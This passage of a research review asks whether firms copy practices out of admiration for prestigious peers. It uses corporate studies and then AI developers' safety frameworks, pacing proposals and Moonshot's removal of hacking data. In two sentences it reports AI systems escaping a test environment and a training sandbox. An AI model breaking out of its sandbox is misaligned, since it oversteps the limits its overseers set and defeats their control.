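Haunschild and Miner judged how good a deal was by its premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. A buyer that pays $140 million for a company with a market value of $100 million pays a 40% premium. A low premium is usually good for the buyer, though a high one may only mean that several companies wanted the same target.

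Haunschild and Miner found all three kinds of copying across 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, each independent of the others. So companies didn't copy large or successful firms merely because those firms used popular banks or got better deals.

Only very clear outcomes influenced companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997) adds that companies sometimes chose banks whose clients had paid high premiums. Haunschild attributed this to the banks being well known and successful. A bank's reputation could apparently make up for a poor record, but choosing a bank for its reputation is different from copying the prestigious companies that had used it.

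Uncertainty, such as difficulty in valuing the target, made companies more likely to choose a popular bank. Its effect on copying particular kinds of firm was less consistent, appearing for some traits but not others. Unsure managers may therefore be influenced more by many adopters of a practice than by a few impressive ones.

These results don't fully establish imitation. A bank that hires better advisers may win large clients first and smaller ones later, without any client copying another. *Interorganizational Imitation and Acquisitions of High-tech Ventures* (Ozmel, Reuer and Wu, 2017) found that a technology venture was more likely to attract a buyer after more companies, or more prominent ones, had bought ventures in its subfield. Here too, later buyers may have copied earlier ones, or a technical advance may have attracted all of them.

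*A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (2020) uses a computer model to show that copying practices common among leading firms can, under some conditions, spread bad ones. A company may not know which practices made the leader successful, so it may copy useless ones, just as someone might copy a good hunter's useless habits.

### Which companies managers want to learn from

A more direct way to study imitation is to watch managers decide whom to copy. In *Learning by Example*, Strang followed 21 teams at a global bank that was benchmarking, or studying other companies' practices for ideas. The teams visited other companies and then recommended changes at the bank.

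Still and Strang (2009), in *Who Does an Elite Organization Emulate?*, analysed which companies the bank approached and which of them influenced it.

| Feature of the other company | Bank more likely to approach it | More influential once visited |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Yes | Yes |
| Executives had moved between it and the bank | Yes | Yes |
| Known for excellence in the area under study | Yes | No |
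| Strong financial performance | No | No |
| Shared board members | No | No |
| Located nearby | No | No |

Prestige mattered even after Still and Strang allowed for financial performance and reputation in the specific area. The teams seem to have given general standing more weight than relevant expertise, unlike the Fijian villagers, who strongly preferred to learn about yams from the best yam grower.

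This is some of the clearest evidence that prestige influences companies, but it comes from a single bank that was itself elite. Managers may also have cited a famous company because its name would help them sell a proposal they already favoured. Strang found that they combined what they saw on their visits with the bank's own aims and their ideas about good management, rather than copying mindlessly.

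*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) used managers' own accounts of the process. The managers said they started from a problem, focused on performance and drew heavily on success stories, but also paid close attention to prestigious firms.

The bank showed only modest interest in other financial companies, although it gave large rival banks some attention. Barnett and colleagues interpret the study as evidence that companies try to differ from their competitors. Rivals may also have been less willing to share their methods. Either way, admiration for prestigious firms in other industries doesn't show that a company will follow a prestigious competitor.

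*Emulation in Academia* reports that administrators at American colleges and universities, which compete for students and staff, tended to emulate institutions like their own, but that reputation and image also influenced their choices.

According to *Follow the leader (or not)*, earlier studies had linked imitation to a firm's size, status and performance but had not considered whether its chief executive's characteristics matter.

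### Does high status free a company to be different?

Prestigious companies may find it easier than others to try an unusual practice. Phillips and Zuckerman argued that organisations in the middle of a status ranking conform most, because they can still rise or fall. Those at the top feel secure enough to depart from convention, and those at the bottom have little to lose.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) describes tests of this in two markets. One covered whether 516 Silicon Valley law firms took up family law, which had less prestige than corporate law, over the 50 years ending in 1996. The other covered stock analysts' recommendations during 1996, when fewer than 5% were to sell. The highest- and lowest-ranked firms were the most willing to offer family law, and the highest- and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to recommend selling.

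This theory predicts that a leading company could adopt a costly new standard early without much risk to its standing, while middle-ranking companies would wait until the standard became normal. They might then adopt it quickly, but for that reason rather than out of admiration for the first adopter. The leader's example could still matter indirectly if it helped make the standard normal.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) studied American symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969. Conductors with middling achievements were the most conventional among Germans and Austrians, whose origins gave them high status in classical music, but the least conventional among other conductors. Prato and colleagues argue that success makes people feel free to deviate only if they also belong to a respected group.

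Companies can inherit status too, as Scottish whisky producers do from their country. A successful company from a less respected place or field might therefore be more cautious than its ranking suggests. Phillips and Zuckerman warned that their theory applies only in a narrow range of settings. One requirement is a ranking stable enough for those at the top to feel secure, which may rule out industries where the leading company changes often.

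### When similar choices don't mean imitation

Researchers often infer imitation when a company adopts a practice after similar companies have done so. Barnett and colleagues list many such studies, on subjects ranging from recycling in schools to savings banks entering new markets. But companies may make the same choice because something else affects them all.

Jensen (2006) studied companies leaving Arthur Andersen, the auditor caught up in the Enron accounting scandal. Companies were more likely to leave when others had left, and Jensen attributed this to imitation by companies worried about their status. But Andersen was collapsing, so its clients had to find another auditor regardless of what other companies did.

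Even when a prestigious company goes first, it may not have influenced the companies that come later. Suppose a regulator announces in January that it will look more closely at safety. A large company with many lawyers and engineers adopts a standard in March, and smaller ones take until September. The smaller companies would appear to have followed the large one, but they might have adopted the standard without it.

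Executives and advisers who work with more than one company create a similar difficulty. Executives who moved between companies were one of the strongest links in Still and Strang's study, but an executive who changes jobs can bring a practice along without the new employer copying the old one. Advisers can also recommend the same practice to many clients.

Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational Imitation*, argued that managers who sit on other companies' boards imitate the acquisitions they see those companies make. This kind of imitation depends on contact and doesn't require prestige. Board ties may also have become less important, since Chu and Davis (2016) report that they no longer explain how practices spread among large US companies.

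Barnett and colleagues used Andersen's collapse for a better test. The collapse was sudden and forced clients to choose a new auditor, so the decision to switch no longer depended on each client's own reasons for leaving. The researchers examined whether 527 of these clients chose or avoided their rivals' auditors, defining rivals as the three next larger and three next smaller firms in the client's industry.

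A company's odds of choosing an auditor were 17.5% lower if that auditor already served one of its smaller rivals. With four large auditors to choose from, this would lower an average chance of 25% to about 22%. The evidence for this effect is only suggestive (*p* ≈ 0.06). Companies showed no clear tendency to choose or avoid the auditors of larger rivals.

Later switches also suggest that companies avoid sharing an auditor with larger rivals. Among 3,073 companies that already used one of the four auditors, about 5% switched in 2003. If a larger rival had just hired their auditor, their odds of leaving were 61% higher, although this result too is significant only at the 10% level.

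The test doesn't rule out a modest amount of copying. Judging from the standard errors, serving a larger rival could have lowered an auditor's odds by up to about 25% or raised them by up to about 13%. The measure of copying is also coarse, because the average auditor already served at least one rival of about two thirds of the companies. Companies also have a reason to avoid sharing an auditor with a competitor, because auditors see confidential information. That reason wouldn't apply to a published safety standard.

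The ideal study of voluntary standards would need something that affects whether the leading company adopts a standard but doesn't directly affect its rivals, like the shady roofs in the Connecticut solar campaign. A court settlement that forced one prestigious company to adopt a standard might work, if its rivals faced no similar threat. Researchers could then see whether those rivals became more likely to adopt the standard than similar companies in another country or industry.

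### Who joined the chemical industry's safety programme?

Responsible Care is a set of environmental and safety codes that the main US chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, following disasters such as the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

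Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company's reputation depended partly on the others. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), suggest that a company as large as DuPont would gain enough from a better industry reputation to take part even if others did little. DuPont was in much the same position as the high-stake leaders in the Munich experiment, who gave more because they gained more.

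King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants from about 1,500 firms. Larger firms, firms that focused on chemicals and better-known firms were more likely to be members. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised it or its brands.

Members also tended to be in more polluting parts of the industry, and their plants released more toxic chemicals than expected for their size and type. Such firms could learn more from the programme, but they could also use membership to protect themselves from criticism. King and Lenox add that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

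There is little sign that these prominent members persuaded many others to join. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so its existing members adopted it together. Participation then grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, a net gain equal to roughly 2% of nonmember firms. The later joiners resembled existing members and may have wanted the association's other services, such as lobbying.

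Outside pressure may also explain why companies adopted the codes. Nash writes in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes that they have emerged in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes the chemical association's environmental efforts as a way to discourage costly new regulation. Companies with the same critics and regulator could reach the same decision without copying a prestigious firm.

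### Did members change what they did?

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

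To see whether membership reduced pollution, King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so an effect would be hard to detect. The results give no sign that the programme made members cut pollution faster, but they don't firmly show that it slowed them down.

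Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry. After 1990, non-members improved faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, members influenced other companies by exposing them to pressure rather than by setting an example they wanted to copy.

The codes covered more than emissions, and members may have improved more in other areas, such as emergency planning. They may also have had fewer easy improvements left to make. Still, counting the companies that signed up would have made the programme look much more successful than measuring their plants' emissions. Organisation researchers call this gap between formal policy and actual conduct decoupling, and *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) traces how the idea developed.

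### What can make companies keep to a standard?

The American nuclear industry had more success with a similar programme. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to oversee, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the government's nuclear regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

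King reached a similar view of other industries in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. A prominent company can help create such a system, but its rivals then have reasons to comply that are unrelated to its prestige.

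The chemical industry later moved in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered King and Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether these changes led members to keep their commitments.

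## Do rivals copy an AI developer's safety practices because of its prestige or mission?

AI developers have adopted similar safety practices, but there is little sign that they did so because they admired whichever company went first. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most developers that have published one did so after promising governments they would. When OpenAI published data about its models in November 2026 and proposed using the measure to limit AI, Anthropic published the same kind of data and disputed the proposal.

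### Three things a rival might respond to

A rival may copy a safety practice because it respects the first mover's technology, trusts the first mover's motives, or thinks the practice is a good idea. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of copying.

| What the rival responds to | How to measure it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standing | Rank on capability tests at the time the developer acted | Rivals copy a practice more often when a higher-ranked developer starts it |
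| Stated mission | Company charter, legal form and sacrifices made for the mission | Among equally capable developers, the one with the more convincing mission attracts more copying |
| The practice itself | Experts' ratings of the practice with the developer's name removed | Rivals copy good practices whoever starts them |

Mission is the hardest to measure, because the leading developers describe theirs in much the same way. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, and OpenAI's main business took the same legal form in October 2025. Comparing what developers give up for their missions would distinguish them better than comparing how they describe those missions.

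Outside safety ratings have a different weakness, which is that a developer's reputation could raise its grade. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, graders assess whole companies and know which company they are grading. If reputation raised a developer's grade, rivals that copied the developer because of its prestige would appear to be copying it because its practices were good.

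### Who published a framework, and when?

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta and xAI | Publish frameworks, xAI's as a draft |
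| April 2025 | OpenAI | Revises its framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites its policy |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Adds a document on meeting legal requirements |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic wanted others to copy it and called this a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) considers the effort a success and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI adopted its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so after eight months.

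The order of publication is weak evidence that Anthropic caused the other two to act. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so all three developers could have taken the idea from METR. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, so the two companies shared a background in thinking about AI risk.

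If OpenAI did copy Anthropic, technical prestige is an unlikely reason, because OpenAI had the higher technical standing in September 2023, when its GPT-4 was the strongest public model. OpenAI might still have respected Anthropic's judgement on safety.

The Seoul commitments explain more of the later spread of safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having detailed policies before the commitments, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit opened. Sixteen companies originally signed the commitments, and four more joined later. Of the twelve published policies METR eventually counted, nine appeared after Seoul. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, the deadline the signatories had accepted.

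All twelve companies had signed, but in late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including the Chinese developers 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu and the French developer Mistral. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. Signing was also voluntary, so companies that already planned to publish a framework may have been more willing to sign. Anthropic's example may also have reached rivals through the summit, by shaping what governments asked for.

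### Similar outlines, different details

The frameworks share an outline. Developers test their models for severe risks, usually during training, before deployment and afterwards. They plan stronger information security and tighter safeguards for more dangerous models, and ways to hold themselves to these plans. METR also notes that in the early policies, developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties.

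This resemblance can't show whom a developer copied, because anyone starting from METR's concept would arrive at much the same outline. Shared arbitrary details would be better evidence. In Henrich and colleagues' account of prestige, a learner who admires a hunter copies the hunter's prayer along with his useful arrow. A developer that copied Anthropic out of admiration might likewise have adopted its numbered "AI Safety Levels".

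The other early developers used their own schemes. OpenAI sorted risks into categories such as "medium", "high" and "critical", and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels". Both companies seem to have taken the general idea and worked out the details themselves, which suggests interest in the practice more than deference to prestige. However, a company might avoid a competitor's terminology out of pride while still copying its policy.

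### Revisions in both directions

In April 2025, OpenAI made its Preparedness Framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises stronger requirements for reducing risks sufficiently. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company but says the framework isn't "much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

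Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under its new policy, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

That last provision resembles conditional cooperation. It means that both careless and careful competitors can influence OpenAI. Any rival with a comparable model could trigger it, regardless of its prestige.

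OpenAI also moved the risk of political manipulation from its framework to its terms of service. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, so it did not copy this part of OpenAI's revision.

Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

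Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic's update added regular reports on each model's risks and a public list of safety goals. GovAI hopes other developers will adopt these additions but worries they will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company that wants to cut costs may find a respected developer's retreat more useful than its original example, because the company can cite the retreat when criticized.

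### What developers give as their reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed account of how one developer's example might influence another. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the media.

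In this account, a rival copies a safety practice because it is losing something it wants, such as researchers. Suppose the practice costs the rival £10 million a year and each experienced researcher is worth £3 million a year to it. Adopting the practice pays off if doing so attracts or retains at least four of them. The rival's managers could decide to adopt it even if they had a low opinion of the company that started it.

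Prestige and mission could still matter by affecting recruitment. Researchers who care about safety may prefer a company with a convincing mission, and more of them will weigh a leading developer's offer against others. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others. He bases this on his own experience and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Comparing records of declined job offers with the dates when rivals changed their practices would be a better test.

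Staff who change jobs can also take practices with them, whatever their new employer thinks of the old one.

Legislation now gives developers another reason to publish a framework. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its work fits emerging legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It adds that some of its internal practices go beyond current law. Once the law requires a document, we can learn much about voluntary copying only from practices that exceed the legal minimum.

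Anthropic argues that voluntary policies, including its own, helped to inform those laws. If so, the first mover influenced its rivals through legislators. A rival can comply to avoid a penalty without admiring the company whose policy informed the law.

None of these explanations mentions a competitor's prestige. This is only weak evidence against prestige having an influence, since companies rarely have reason to announce that they are imitating a competitor. The followers in Pittsburgh hardly ever mentioned the gold stars either, even though they seem to have copied the people who wore them.

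### A Chinese developer limits its model's hacking skills

It is easier to tell whether rivals copy a safety practice for its merits or for its developer's prestige when a less prominent developer adopts it first. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data.

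*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in two stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the material left in.

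| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so Moonshot gave up a small lead over it on this test.

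Moonshot cited risk as its reason for curbing the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot justified the hacking ability that remained by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

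Under that justification, Moonshot's restraint depends on what leading developers release rather than on how carefully they behave. If closed models become better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open model three months later and still follow its principle. To make Moonshot more cautious, a leading developer would have to hold back its own models, not just publish an admirable policy.

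Moonshot also had its own reasons to look responsible. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips, and that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the launch. The proposal probably came too late to explain changes made during training, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance.

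Other developers' next actions will be more informative than Moonshot's motives. If American companies with higher standing start removing the same material from open models and publishing the same comparison, prestige can't be the reason. If only smaller Chinese developers do so, either Moonshot's standing among them or their common regulator could explain it.

### OpenAI proposes a limit and Anthropic answers

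In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first suggested a common measure and published OpenAI's own figures. On November 30, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree on limits that would loosen as safety methods improved.

The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It follows from the model's average prediction error, or loss:

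perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely next pieces of text. Cutting the loss to 1.9 lowers the perplexity to about 6.7. Lower scores mean better predictions. Under the proposal, a developer would stop at an agreed score until it could show adequate safeguards.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that without common rules, cautious developers would fall behind.

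Anthropic replied on December 4, twelve days after Pachocki's article. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called the article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind". He agreed that loss is useful for research but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not capture.

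Anthropic copied OpenAI's disclosure, which looks like reciprocity, since OpenAI had given up some secrecy and Anthropic did the same. It disputed the limit on its merits. If OpenAI's prestige had driven the reply, Anthropic should have been more willing to accept the limit, and if hostility to a rival had driven it, Anthropic would not have needed to publish its figures.

An outside analysis, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, supports part of Kaplan's objection. Ivanov measured how much open-weight models improved over time when their perplexity stayed the same. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (plausible range 35% to 75%), so a cap on perplexity might slow progress by half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, especially if a cap gave developers a reason to work harder on later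 stages of training.

Each company also has a commercial interest in which measure is chosen. A limit on training loss would first restrict the developer that is best at the first stage of training, so a developer's technical objection can be sound and also serve its own interests.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was the leader here. Semafor reported that Anthropic had called in June for the option to slow or pause AI development, and Amodei published a longer plan in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* then gave figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the need for "shared" safety measures outweighed the downside of informing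 competitors. Pachocki linked the word "shared" to Amodei's September essay.

Influence may also have run in the other direction. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "I really hope Google crushes them", reports that Anthropic credited OpenAI in a footnote with starting risk assessments of internal training and deployment that summer. When two companies respond to each other every few weeks, it is as hard to tell who is influencing whom as in experiments with repeated rounds.

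Outside pressure may have hurried both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for its figures and adding "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic released its own curve soon afterwards. That sequence fits Amodei's idea that competition for a good reputation spreads safety practices, though here Anthropic was the company under pressure. OpenAI also had an incident to respond to. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox and the company suspended work on its strongest models.

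Another part of Amodei's November essay may offer a better test. InfoQ reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Many developers could decide on their own that some delay is wise, but few would choose exactly 14 days, so rivals that adopt that number without a law requiring it probably took it from Anthropic.

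### When others see the mission as self-interest

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was using fears about safety to win regulation that would suit it and harm startups. Amodei replied in a public statement that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported applied only to the largest developers.

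Anthropic and OpenAI met similar suspicion when they called for limits in November 2026. InfoQ quotes one internet user who accused Anthropic of exploiting public alarm to win a privileged federal charter, and OpenAI of seeking a freeze before its money ran out. Such comments illustrate how a call for common rules can look like an attempt to hold competitors back, but a few hostile comments don't show what most people think, let alone rival executives.

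Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In the essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If two of them are three months apart, six weeks is almost half the gap.

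The solar panel experiments suggest that a sacrifice of that size should be more convincing than a mission statement. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost, or whether Anthropic would have started on time without it. Anthropic also had more reason than usual to care about its public image. It had gone public on November 19, eleven days before the announcement, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

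A rival's distrust of the first mover matters most when the rival has to rely on the first mover's judgement of a risk. It matters less when the rival can check the argument itself, as Kaplan could with OpenAI's measure, or when recruits and regulators want the practice anyway. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators based inside the company, who could help reduce this distrust if they publish what they see.

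### How to test the effect of a developer's name

None of the experiments described so far varied which AI developer introduced a safety practice while keeping the practice the same. A survey experiment could do this with staff who work on safety, policy and products at AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their loss curves, so a researcher could truthfully tell one group that Anthropic had done this and another that OpenAI had. A third group would read only that "a developer" had done it. Everyone would then rate the practice and say whether their own employer should adopt it.

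Real developers' names convey both technical standing and mission, so a second part of the study could separate the two by using openly fictional developers. It would randomly vary whether the developer ranks first or fifth in capability, whether it has a public-benefit mission, and whether the practice delayed its next model. Half the participants would also learn that independent experts had found the practice effective. If standing mattered less to that half, people were probably treating it as a sign of the practice's quality. An unchanged effect would fit a wish to be associated with a leading company.

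A researcher needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. Detecting an effect of 0.33, the size that Kraft-Todd and colleagues found in their third solar experiment, would take about 150 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 400. Enough people work at AI companies for either study, but few of them decide company policy, and their employers may not do what they recommend.

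A field experiment could measure adoption directly. A neutral organisation might send letters containing the same model policy to 60 smaller developers that don't yet have one. Half the letters would name the well-known company that uses the policy, and the other half would mention only "a leading developer". As with the TechnoServe letters, any difference would come from the name. If 20% of companies adopted the policy without the name, a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the name raised adoption to more than 50%. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with several policies to find a smaller effect, and to run it where no law already requires the practice.
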